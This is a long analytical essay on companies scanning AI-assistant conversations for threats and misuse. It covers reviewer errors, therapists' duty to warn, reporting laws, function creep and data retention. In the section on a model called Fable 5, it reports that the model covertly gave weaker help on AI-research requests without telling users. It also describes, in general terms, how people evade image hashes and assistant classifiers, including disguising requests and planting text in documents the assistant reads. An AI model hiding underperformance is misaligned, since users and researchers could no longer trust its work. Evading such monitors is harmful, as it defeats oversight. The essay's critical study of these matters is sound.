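The Florida woman who says she used Claude as a diary had also named a target, her local sheriff's office. People still dispute whether Anthropic's flag was correct. She had made a threat in writing, so the flag was correct if that was what Anthropic was looking for. If it was looking for people who are going to attack someone, the answer depends on what she intended, which the reviewer could only guess from the text.

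Anthropic may not learn from her trial whether its reviewer was right. A jury could convict her of making a written threat even if she never meant to hurt anyone, or acquit her because she did not expect anyone to read the entry, even if she was dangerous.

It is still hard to blame the reviewer much. Someone who reads a threat against a named police station and cannot ask what the writer meant can report it, which may lead to a needless police visit, or say nothing, which may result in deaths. The system deserves more of the criticism, because it showed a stranger an entry that its author thought she was writing to herself.

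### A photograph for the doctor

The fourth case is older and comes from photo scanning. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for pictures so that a doctor could look at them before a video appointment, and the father took them on his Android phone, which copied them to Google's servers. Two days later, Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022.

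Google's classifier for new abuse images had flagged the pictures, and a human reviewer had agreed. Google reported the father, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. They served a warrant on Google for everything in his account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had taken place. He could not reach the father by phone or email to tell him, because Google had provided both services and had cut them off.

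This was a false positive, and it got past the first reviewers in the chain that Levy and Robinson relied on. The police, at the end of the chain, caught the mistake, so Levy and Robinson were right about wrongful arrests. But the father had already lost years of emails and photographs, and Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

The Google reviewer did not know why the picture had been taken. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, so they had looked for a medical explanation and not found one. The nurse's request would have explained the picture, but the photograph did not show it. The police found the explanation by examining much more of the man's private life than Google's reviewer had. More context makes human review more accurate, but it also takes more privacy from the person under suspicion.

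### Therapists and the duty to warn

Therapists have faced the same problem for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the student, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if that requires breaking confidentiality.

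The student's psychologist had made a referral to the police, but it failed. The court held that a therapist's duty is to the victim, so telling the police may not be enough, and the therapist may have to warn her directly.

California later wrote a narrower version of the duty into its statutes. It differs from OpenAI's policy in several ways:

| | Therapist in California | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
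| What triggers a warning | A patient's serious threat of physical violence | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Identifiable victim needed | Yes | No |
| Who gets the warning | The victim and the police | The police |
| Knowledge of the person | Treatment, often over months | Text |
| Source of the obligation | Law | Company policy |

OpenAI's test is broader than the therapist's in one important respect, because it lets OpenAI report someone who has threatened nobody in particular. That is odd, since the therapist is better placed to judge. Mass shooters often have no identifiable victim in mind, which is the usual defence of the broader test, but it means reviewers must assess threats with no particular target, which the law does not expect of trained clinicians.

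The court based the therapist's duty on the special relationship with the patient, because people generally have no legal duty to control what others do. Families of victims at Tumbler Ridge have sued OpenAI, and cases like theirs will test whether a company that runs an assistant has a similar relationship with its users. Users confide in assistants as they would in a therapist, and the company can watch and ban them. But the company isn't treating its users, and it has hundreds of millions of them.

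Critics of *Tarasoff* also argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and that the most dangerous would then go without treatment. The same argument applies directly to AI assistants. There is some evidence for it. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. States differ in many other ways, so a single study can't settle the question, but the result gives reason to doubt that more reporting must mean fewer deaths. Texas's supreme court refused to create the duty in 1999.

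### Laws that require reports

American law allows, but does not require, communications companies to give information to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The federal duty to report covers child abuse material and related crimes, not threats to kill. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, not to the police.

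Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The threat need not be imminent, so the threshold is lower than OpenAI's. It is less clear whether the duty covers private conversations with an assistant, because they may not count as hosting, which means storing material for users.

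In Canada, federal ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, pressed for a national standard on when AI companies must report to the police. At present, the same threat may lead to a police report from one company and a refusal from another company's assistant. The public could debate a common standard, every company would have to apply it, and users could find out what it was.

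A legal duty to report would also lead companies to send the police every case that looks bad, even doubtful ones, if they could be fined for failing to report but faced no penalty for reporting an innocent person. British police already receive far more industry reports about child abuse than they can turn into arrests. Those reports often include an illegal image, while reports of threats would mostly contain only text.

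A therapist can't avoid hearing what a patient says, but a company learns about threats mainly because it scans for them. A duty to report only the threats it discovers would therefore give a company a reason to scan less. Lawmakers could require companies to scan as well as report. In the United States, that could make the scan a government search under the Fourth Amendment, which would give defendants an argument for excluding the evidence.

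## Evasion and deliberate false alarms

Reviewers exist to catch a scanner's accidental errors, but people can also cause errors on purpose. Some alter material so that a scanner misses it. Others make an innocent person look guilty, or raise so many false alarms that nobody can check them all. Abelson and colleagues expected both to make client-side scanning much less useful to the police than its supporters hoped. Their argument from evasion also fits assistants:

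1. People who plan serious harm have the strongest reason to avoid a scanner.
2. Anyone who makes the effort can avoid it.
3. Almost everyone else has no reason to try, so the company goes on scanning them.
4. So the scanner mainly catches careless offenders, while it searches everyone.

Evasion makes scanning less useful without reducing the privacy that innocent people lose. If half of the people planning violence learned to avoid the illustrative scanner, it would correctly flag 450 people a week instead of 900 and still wrongly flag about a million, so only one flag in about 2,200 would be correct. The benefit would fall by more than half if the most dangerous people were the ones who avoided it.

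### What happened to image scanners

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from images. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) made small changes that stopped a perceptual hash from recognising more than 99.9% of their images, even though the images still looked the same to a person. A company could respond by accepting looser matches, but Abelson and colleagues pointed out that this would flag vastly more images, too many for people to review.

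An early version of Apple's NeuralHash was already on iPhones in 2021, and outsiders reverse-engineered it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made pictures that falsely matched other pictures, and they released a toolkit for making more. Apple had planned a second, secret check on its servers for this kind of attack, but the speed of the work shows that hard-to-read code does little to protect a scanner once millions of people have a copy.

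Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) are less pessimistic. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, they tested NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, and found that under realistic limits all three held up well against attackers with no inside knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.9% figure, which Jain and colleagues also reached without inside knowledge. The two teams probably disagreed about what a realistic attacker can do.

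There is less dispute about attackers who know how the function works. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that gave the same results on a large set of test images. They could then cause both misses and false matches almost every time. Microsoft shares PhotoDNA only under a confidentiality agreement, and companies normally run it on their servers, so keeping a scanner off people's phones does not guarantee that it stays secret.

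Scanners also miss copies that nobody has altered to fool them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found that NeuralHash often gave different fingerprints to pictures that should have had the same fingerprint. Apple still ships NeuralHash on its devices for a purpose it has not disclosed.

### Scanners that stay on the server

An AI company's classifier is much harder to study than NeuralHash was. Anyone with a copy of Apple's software could privately test as many pictures as they liked, but testing an assistant's classifier means sending every attempt to the company one is trying to fool, and the attempts themselves look suspicious. Abelson and colleagues made a similar point about extracting a model by querying it repeatedly. The only real defence they knew of was to keep the model on a trusted server, monitor the queries and cut off anyone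 who seemed to be trying to extract it.

The company can also compare accounts, as email providers do to find spam. Spammers have tried to fool filters for decades, even by marking their own messages as "not spam". Because providers keep updating the filters, they still work well enough that most people rarely think about them.

Scanners can still be evaded when they run on servers. Abelson and colleagues cited research in which Qingying Hao and colleagues evaded server-side image scanners although they could submit only a few queries. Testers have also bypassed classifiers that guard AI assistants.

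Assistants also reveal more about what they detect than Apple's scanner would have. Apple designed its system so that the phone could not tell whether a photo had matched. An assistant's user usually finds out when a classifier has blocked an answer, and always finds out about a ban, so people can learn roughly where the limits are.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model deliberately gave weaker help with requests aimed at developing advanced language models, and did not tell the user. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. After the outcry, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. WinBuzzer (2026) noted that people may find a visible safeguard easier to probe. Anthropic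 was still right to change it, because a hidden safeguard misleads everyone the classifier flags by mistake, and they cannot find out why their results are poor.

Users rarely learn that a conversation was flagged for human review unless the company acts, so they can't easily practise avoiding review.

Requests to an assistant are also harder to disguise from a scanner than photos are. A person can alter a photo to fool software without spoiling it, because the photo only has to look right to another person. A request has to stay clear enough for the model to help, and the classifier may be a version of the same model, so a disguise that hides the request from the classifier may also keep the assistant from understanding it.

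An assistant can help with part of a project without any sign of the project's purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that bad actors probe its safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts and disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes a similar point. Both companies were explaining why they want to analyse conversations over time, so they had an interest in stressing the problem. Still, they were admitting that a scanner checking one exchange at a time can miss the people they worry about most, which is close to what the critics say.

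### Leaving for another model

The easiest way to avoid a scanner is to use something else. Abelson and colleagues thought most people would stay on a scanned messaging app because their friends were there, while motivated groups would move together. People can change AI assistants without their friends moving too. Anyone can use another company's assistant or download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run on their own computers. No provider can see or scan conversations with a model run this way.

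Hackers who leave to avoid scanning lose access to the strongest commercial models, which puts them at a disadvantage as long as downloadable models are worse. Scanning for cyberattacks can therefore do some good even when it only drives attackers away, though it will do less if downloadable models catch up.

Someone who plans to attack a former partner doesn't need an assistant's help, so they lose very little by using a different model or not mentioning the plan. The people whom OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the police in the known cases had apparently written their threats in plain words. A scanner for violence finds only people who choose to write such things where a company can read them. Some of them may want to be noticed, which would be a good reason to respond, though not always with a police visit.

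Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group could surely have run its own model, but it used Claude, which Anthropic monitors. So the second premise overstates how readily experts leave monitored services. However, Anthropic can describe only the groups it caught, so its report would not include those that moved to their own models.

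Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the cases in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable and most heavily guarded models. The stricter safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have chosen models with looser ones. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and Fable had been public for less than three months at the end of the period the report covers.

### Is it worth catching the careless?

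Defenders of scanning can accept most of the argument from evasion and still reject its conclusion, because a scanner that skilled offenders can evade may still catch most others. Levy and Robinson took this view of offenders who tamper with an app. They thought services could make tampering harder and detect some of it, and that the remaining evasion would not make the scanner useless.

Many offenders are careless. Matching against known images is the easiest kind of scanning to anticipate, and companies have done it openly for years, yet most of Anthropic's thousands of reports to NCMEC still come from such matches. Some of these reports may concern the same users, but they show that many people upload known abuse images to a service that checks for them. Child-protection groups rely on this carelessness. When EU lawmakers let lapse a temporary law that allowed companies to look for such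 material, in April 2026, ECPAT International and 246 other organisations called detection at scale essential because it leads to investigations.

Professional criminals also make mistakes. Anthropic found that one member of a data-theft ring had exposed his own server's address and several of his passwords while breaking into other people's systems. Avoiding detection takes constant attention because a scanner can catch a single lapse.

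The weakness of this reply is that evasion may not stay difficult. One skilled person can write a tool that thousands of unskilled people use, as the NeuralHash toolkit showed. AI can also do some of the work. The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Antivirus software is not a conversation scanner, but the example suggests that the difficulty of evasion will be a weaker argument in five years than it is now.

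How much evasion matters depends on the crime. Many people commit fraud or share abuse images, so catching the careless ones prevents a lot of harm. With biological weapons, a single success could be catastrophic, and a scanner that stops only careless people leaves the worst risk in place. The scanner still has some value there, because someone who needs an assistant's help to make a weapon lacks some expertise. But a company can provide much of that protection by blocking the answer, without sending anyone's conversation to a reviewer.

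### Making an innocent person look guilty

Abelson and colleagues also worried about people who trigger a scanner on purpose. Protesters or criminals could try to disable it by flooding the company with harmless pictures that match its list. A company that scans text could face the same problem if people sent it thousands of fake threats, which would leave its reviewers less time for real ones. It could limit the damage by grouping similar messages and blocking the accounts that sent them.

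An attacker can also target one person. Abelson and colleagues noted that people already harass journalists by sending them child abuse images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities. They feared that automatic reporting would let people do this on a larger scale, and that a government might use it to frame a dissident abroad and then pressure them into informing. They acknowledged that this was already possible with server-side scanning.

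Levy and Robinson relied on human review, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also recommends. It works well when an innocent picture has a false fingerprint, but much less well when an attacker sends someone a real illegal picture, because reviewers will correctly confirm that it is illegal. They would also need to know how the recipient came to have it.

Planted text is more like the real illegal picture than the innocent one. If someone else types a threat into a user's account, the words still read as a real threat, and a careful reviewer may have good reason to be alarmed. Unwanted text can get into a transcript in several ways.

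One way to set off a false alarm on someone else's account is to plant text in something the assistant reads, such as a shared document or a web page, since classifiers may check that too. The provider should be able to tell that the user didn't type the text, because it reached the model as a file or a search result. It could then block a dangerous answer without holding the text against the user. An automatic system that only counts flags might not make that distinction.

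Deliberate false alarms are harder to detect when other people can use the victim's account. Families share tablets, couples know each other's passwords, and people leave laptops open at work. Abelson and colleagues stressed that abusive partners, relatives and personal rivals often have this kind of access. A threat typed by an ex-husband looks the same to a reviewer as one typed by the account's owner. Login times or locations might show who typed it, but the company or the police would have to examine more of the victim's private life to clear them, as happened to the father in San Francisco.

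Stolen credentials already cause this problem, although the thieves usually want free access to a model and aren't trying to frame anyone. In one case that Anthropic described, an attacker used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the misuse came from an innocent customer's account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so a provider can spot the theft only by noticing a change in the account's behaviour. Monitoring over time therefore protects the customer when a key is stolen.

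The account's owner is often the best person to say that someone else wrote a message, but only if the company shows them the message. If the company showed people what triggered a ban, a few real offenders would learn something about the scanner. That harm is small because the company has already cut them off, and it is worth accepting because an innocent person can't explain a threat they have never seen.

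## Extending a scanner to new purposes

The company that runs a scanner decides what it looks for, and a government or a court can pressure the company to change that. In 2021 Apple planned to scan iPhones for child abuse images and promised to refuse any government that asked it to search for anything else. Two years later it gave this kind of pressure as one of its reasons for abandoning the plan.

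Written out, the objection from function creep has four premises and a prediction:

1. A scanner that can find one kind of content can find others.
2. Someone with influence over the company will want it to search for more.
3. Only a policy or a law prevents this, and people can change both.
4. Users can't see what the scanner looks for, so they won't notice a change.
5. So a scanner introduced for a purpose that most people accept will probably come to serve purposes they would have rejected.

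The premises are all plausible, but they are better evidence that a scanner could be extended to new purposes than that it will be. Email companies have run spam filters for decades without turning them into tools for political censorship. Some extensions are also acceptable. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist propaganda, extending a technique that companies had first used widely against child abuse images, and few people minded. An extension is objectionable when the people whose content is scanned would have refused it or never find out about it.

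### How hard it is to change the target

Extending a perceptual-hash scanner to a new target takes some work, because the curator needs the actual picture before adding its fingerprint to the list. A government could use such a scanner to find everyone who has saved a particular cartoon of its president, but not everyone who dislikes him. An ordinary classifier can find more abstract things, but its developers have to collect examples, often thousands, and retrain it.

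A scanner built on a language model may need only a new written instruction to serve a new purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that reads a policy alongside a piece of content and decides whether the content breaks the policy. Developers can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Someone could add a sentence to the policy and have a rough scanner for people organising a strike running the same afternoon. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, and that its method takes more computing power.

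This makes the first premise much stronger for assistants than it was for Apple's photo scanner. It also helps critics in one way, because anyone can read an instruction in plain English, unlike a list of fingerprints or a trained classifier. If companies published their instructions or showed them to auditors, outsiders could spot a new target quickly. Companies mostly publish only broad categories, partly because attackers would study anything more detailed.

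Adding categories also makes users more likely to be wrongly flagged, even when nobody objects to the categories themselves, because each classifier makes its own mistakes. If a classifier flags 0.05% of queries, the rate Anthropic measured for its weapons classifier, someone who sends 1,000 queries a year has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. With ten such classifiers flagging independently, the chance is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or about 99%. Real classifiers overlap in their mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that judges each new category on its own will underestimate the combined risk.

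### Green Dam and Cleanfeed

In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered computer makers to include a program called Green Dam Youth Escort with every PC sold in the country from 1 July. The ministry described it as a filter to protect children from pornography. Scott Wolchok, Randy Yao and Alex Halderman, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, analyzed the program in June. They found that it also monitored what people typed in other applications and searched for both obscene and political phrases. The political phrases included references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999. When someone typed a forbidden phrase, Green Dam closed the application.

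The case shows how easily a filter can serve a purpose that its sponsor doesn't advertise. It is weaker evidence that filters gradually expand to new purposes, because the political terms were already there when the researchers first looked. A state that was already censoring the internet is also a poor guide to how a company will behave in a country with independent courts.

The three researchers could find the hidden terms because Green Dam ran on people's own computers. Outsiders can't take apart a classifier that scans AI conversations on a company's servers, and test messages won't reveal flags that lead only to human review. Abelson and colleagues considered it a weakness that criminals could study a scanner on the phone, but the same access lets outsiders check it for secret targets.

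Protests from Chinese users, foreign governments and industry groups led the ministry to postpone the Green Dam requirement the day before it was due to take effect. In August the minister said that people would not have to install the software on their home computers, though schools and internet cafés would still use it.

A British case fits the pattern of gradual extension better. In 2004 the telecoms company BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block web pages that showed child abuse. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT fought the request and lost. The judge considered the cost to BT modest, and BT already had the technology. In 2014 the court ordered internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods.

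Cleanfeed blocked websites and did not search private messages, so less was at stake. Judges also ordered the extensions in open court, with published reasons and a chance to appeal. But the case shows that a tool can be extended to new purposes without a bad government. A rights holder with a reasonable complaint noticed that the tool already existed, and it would have been harder to persuade a judge to make BT build one from nothing.

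### Europe's temporary exception

European Union law normally forbids companies to scan private messages. In 2021 the EU made a three-year exception for services that look for child sexual abuse, and lawmakers later extended it to April 2026. They have also been negotiating a permanent law, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2022. Critics call both the exception and the proposed law "Chat Control".

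In March 2026 the European Parliament refused another extension of the exception (Euronews, *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire*, 2026). The majority on the automated assessment of unknown material was a single vote, according to the campaigner Patrick Breyer, quoted in a later update to Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025). The exception lapsed in April, but some large technology companies went on scanning. Meister called this illegal in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026).

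The exception was back by July. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, got it through with a political manoeuvre. The new version runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. By then, a measure meant to last three years will have been in force for more than six. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wants to make it permanent.

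Temporary measures survive partly because people come to rely on their results. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that, during the autumn talks, the Council insisted that a new law not lower the amount of abuse material that companies now detect. That amount might fall if companies searched only individual suspects, which is a serious concern because some detections lead to children who need help. The Council's demand also means that anyone proposing a narrower scanner has to justify detecting less, while nobody had to justify the current amount when the exception began.

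However, the range of content that companies could be made to scan has mostly shrunk. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan encrypted messages, using client-side scanning. A July 2025 draft limited compulsory scanning to images and web addresses, while earlier versions had included text and audio, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. That November, the Council dropped compulsory scanning from its position. By June 2026, the institutions had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content. Five years after it began, the exception still covers only child sexual abuse, so those who expected scanning to spread quickly to other crimes have been wrong so far.

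The main dispute now is whether companies may scan for new images and grooming. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarises the positions set out in a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others support scanning for known and new images, and some want known images only. The Parliament would allow scanning only for known images, and only in searches of specific users that a judge has approved. France and Hungary consider grooming a red line. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *Chat Control 2* that the Council presidency, too, insists that the new rules must not hinder voluntary scanning for any of the three in unencrypted messages.

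Adding grooming is technically the biggest step of the three, though it may not look like function creep because all three serve the same purpose. A company can search for known images with a list of fingerprints, but to find grooming it has to interpret conversations, and a system that does that is much easier to redirect to other purposes than a list is. Legislators who accept this step for good reasons still remove a practical barrier to other uses, and they then need a legal restriction to replace it.

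By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter against the EU's "Chat Control" proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Alvy's *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (2026) reports that the total passed 650 by the next day and that the letter was the fifth of its kind since 2023. The signatories expect the system's functions to expand gradually, and warn that undemocratic governments could use it to detect memes critical of them in real time. They support searching only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. Limiting searches in this way would considerably weaken the function creep argument, since a judge would have to approve each search and could refuse one with a new purpose. It would also miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects,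 and finding them is the main reason for scanning everyone.

Even the agreement on encryption may not hold. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies introduce client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next talks between the institutions are planned for 8 December. Reuter considered a deal far from certain. Without one, the temporary exception will continue until April 2028.

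### Categories, uses and recipients

AI companies have changed their scanning far faster than the EU has changed its law. People tend to call all such changes function creep, but a company can look for a new category of content, use the same data for something else, or pass it to a new recipient, and each needs a different justification. These are some of the changes since 2023:

| Date | Change | What was new |
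|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's moderation tool for developers starts to label instructions for wrongdoing | Category |
| September 2025 | OpenAI starts alerting parents if a teenager shows signs of acute distress | Recipient |
| January 2026 | OpenAI brings in age prediction for ChatGPT | Use |
| April 2026 | OpenAI announces trusted contacts for adults | Recipient |
| June 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with a safeguard against work on advanced AI | Category |
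| June 2026 | OpenAI discloses that risky requests can lead to checks on everything an account sends to certain models | Use |
| October 2026 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence | Use |

OpenAI's moderation tool covered four broad subjects at the start of 2023 and six by the end of 2024, after OpenAI added harassment and illicit activity. The number of categories rose from seven to thirteen over the same period, but this exaggerates the growth because several of the new categories only divided up old ones. For example, OpenAI separated an intention to self-harm from instructions for it.

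New uses matter more than new categories. The moderation tool could already label text about self-harm in 2023, but OpenAI's investigators did not yet search users' conversations for it. OpenAI later extended its scanning to suicidal users mostly by doing more with signs it could already detect, so users would have seen little change in the list of categories.

OpenAI's age prediction uses information the company already had. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, the times of day the person is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. People it judges to be minors get stricter settings. An adult it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie, but that means giving up more private information. The aim is good, and an adult loses little by spending a few days with a teenager's settings. Still, people who signed up in 2023 had little reason to expect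 that the times they used ChatGPT would later help decide what it would discuss with them.

OpenAI's "safety context" now lets a sign of danger in one conversation affect later, unrelated ones. This makes sense for someone who is assembling an attack in pieces. But if the system flags someone by mistake, the error can also carry over into their later conversations, somewhat like a reputation they can't see.

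Passing information to a new recipient usually has the most serious consequences, because the company can't take it back. Even if the company later stops scanning for a category, a parent who received an alert will still know what it said. OpenAI's rule on telling the police also became broader within eight months.

The cryptographers mainly feared governments that would demand more surveillance. For AI assistants, the pressure to extend scanning has often come from bereaved families, journalists and ministers who complained that a company had done too little. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced questions about why it had not reported the attacker, and few people asked why it had read the conversations at all. The cryptographers were clearly right that someone would want more searched, though the motives here are mostly decent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly lists ordinary political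 opinions among the things it scans for.

### Protecting the company's own business

Scanning for attempts to copy a model comes closest to what critics mean by function creep. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather Claude's answers for training their own models. Anthropic had built classifiers to detect such campaigns, and it planned to share technical signs of them with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The scanning therefore had a commercial purpose, at least in part, and some of the intended recipients were Anthropic's competitors.

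This harms almost no ordinary users. Anthropic was looking for thousands of coordinated accounts, and any business may protect itself from fraud. But the precedent should worry users, because the company alone decides how to divide its attention between preventing harm and protecting its market position.

The safeguard against advanced AI development is harder to judge. Anthropic may have a sincere safety reason for it, because AI that speeds up AI research is one of the dangers its own safety policy covers. It would also have a commercial reason to slow down rival developers, and outsiders could not tell from the scanner which reason motivated it. Researchers' objections made Anthropic stop hiding the safeguard, which should reassure critics of function creep somewhat, but people can object to a hidden measure only after they learn of it.

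### Project Lily

People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. The news site 404 Media revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to evaluate real conversations in a programme called Project Lily. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question and whether it was condescending, sycophantic or used too many emojis. They work separately from the safety teams that look for threats and self-harm.

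OpenAI tries to remove identifying details before review, but it admitted that some sensitive information can get through, especially in shorter sessions. Reviewers also reportedly see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include past prompts, hobbies, background and possibly location. A reviewer can read someone's conversation even if that person wrote nothing alarming and no classifier flagged them.

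Project Lily is a weaker example of function creep than it first appears, because OpenAI has long used consumer conversations to improve its models unless users opt out, which they have been able to do since 2023. The project did not extend a scanner or divert conversations collected for safety to product testing. It shows instead that one store of conversations serves several purposes at once, and that many users know about none of them. One person involved in the reviews told 404 Media that many users may not realise people can read their chats.

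The memory summary is a better example. ChatGPT compiles it so that the assistant can give more useful answers, and contractors then use it to grade those answers. The two purposes are related, but a person who is glad that an assistant remembers their divorce might well refuse to let a contractor read about it. If OpenAI ever asked these contractors to report threats they came across, that would add another use and a new recipient inside the company. Such changes usually happen after a tragedy, when they are easy to defend.

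### What would make a limit binding

Companies already limit their use of conversations in privacy policies and help pages, but many of these limits are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. OpenAI's policy allows authorised staff and service providers to read conversations for specific purposes, including improving its models. A company that reserves the right to use data for "safety" can start scanning for any category of content it considers dangerous without violating its policy. A useful limit would name the permitted categories, uses and recipients, and forbid everything else.

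A company can also break a written promise, or drop it when the product changes. Most business customers with zero data retention lost it for Anthropic's most capable models, even though they had more bargaining power than individual users have. Consumers usually get an announcement and must either accept the new terms or leave.

European data-protection law goes further. Companies may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Compatibility depends on factors such as the new use's connection to the old one, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. By this test, age prediction is probably easier to defend than giving contractors a summary of someone's private life. But the test is vague, and regulators usually apply it long after the new use has begun.

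The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that companies may be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly change their terms to use people's data in new ways. The warning gives companies a reason to announce such changes, but it does much less to prevent the changes they announce.

An expiry date is another way to bind a company. The EU put one on the legal exception that allowed scanning, so politicians had to defend the exception in public every few years, and in March 2026 they lost the vote. However, some companies kept scanning after the exception lapsed, and it returned a few months later. An expiry date needs a regulator who will enforce it immediately. For assistants, a new scanning category could lapse after a year unless the company publishes what the scans found, how often they were wrong and why the category is still necessary.

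Public reporting would help only if the figures were detailed enough. For example, without a breakdown by reason, outsiders can't tell whether a new category caused much of the steep rise in Anthropic's bans in 2026. Anthropic already divides its child abuse reports by type, so it could do something similar for bans.

The strongest safeguard would be a law requiring companies to publish a dated list of what their scanners look for, how the results are used and who receives them, before any change takes effect. Independent auditors would compare the list with the scanners' actual instructions. Levy and Robinson proposed something similar for lists of abuse images. It might work better for scanners that follow written instructions, because auditors can read those instructions, though they would also have to test whether the model follows them. Companies could show auditors the thresholds and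 detailed wording while keeping them secret from attackers.

No audit can stop a parliament from openly requiring companies to search for something new. Voters would at least know about it and could object, as people did over Green Dam and Fable 5. Any such rule also has to cover conversations the company already holds, because people can't withdraw what they have confided in an assistant once the purposes of scanning change.

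## What stored conversations expose

The last of the cryptographers' four objections was exposure. Material that a company gathers in order to scan it may reach hackers, dishonest staff or hostile governments. This can harm people even if the scanner never flags anyone by mistake and nobody extends it to a new purpose. For assistants, the objection comes in three steps:

1. To detect some kinds of misuse, a company has to keep conversations that it would otherwise delete.
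2. Hackers, insiders, courts and the police can all get hold of what a company keeps.
3. So scanning exposes innocent people's conversations, and the longer the company keeps them, the more it exposes.

Plenty of recent evidence supports the second step. The first step is true only of some scanning and some customers, and defenders of scanning have their best replies against that step.

### Scanning and storing are separate

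Companies can scan conversations without storing them. OpenAI's moderation tool for developers, for example, labels a piece of text and keeps no copy. Companies can also store conversations for years without ever scanning them. ChatGPT would keep a history even if there were no scanning, because people like to go back to old chats.

Scanning and storage also call for different remedies. Deleting the text an hour later does not help people who dislike having a machine judge their private thoughts, and people who fear hackers have little reason to mind a classifier that keeps no copy.

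Scanning requires storage mainly when the evidence of misuse is spread over many requests, as in best-of-N attacks. The company could catch crude repetition by storing only a count of blocked requests, without their text. But the count would not detect a campaign of requests that each look innocent, because the classifier would block none of them.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept every prompt and answer from its most capable models for 30 days, including when customers reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The three-week attack with a stolen AI key supports Anthropic's argument for looking at requests together, because 30 days of records would cover the whole attack, while one day of records would cover about a twentieth of it. Thirty days would cover only part of an espionage campaign that lasts for months,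 so the figure is a compromise, and Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose 30 days over 10 or 60.

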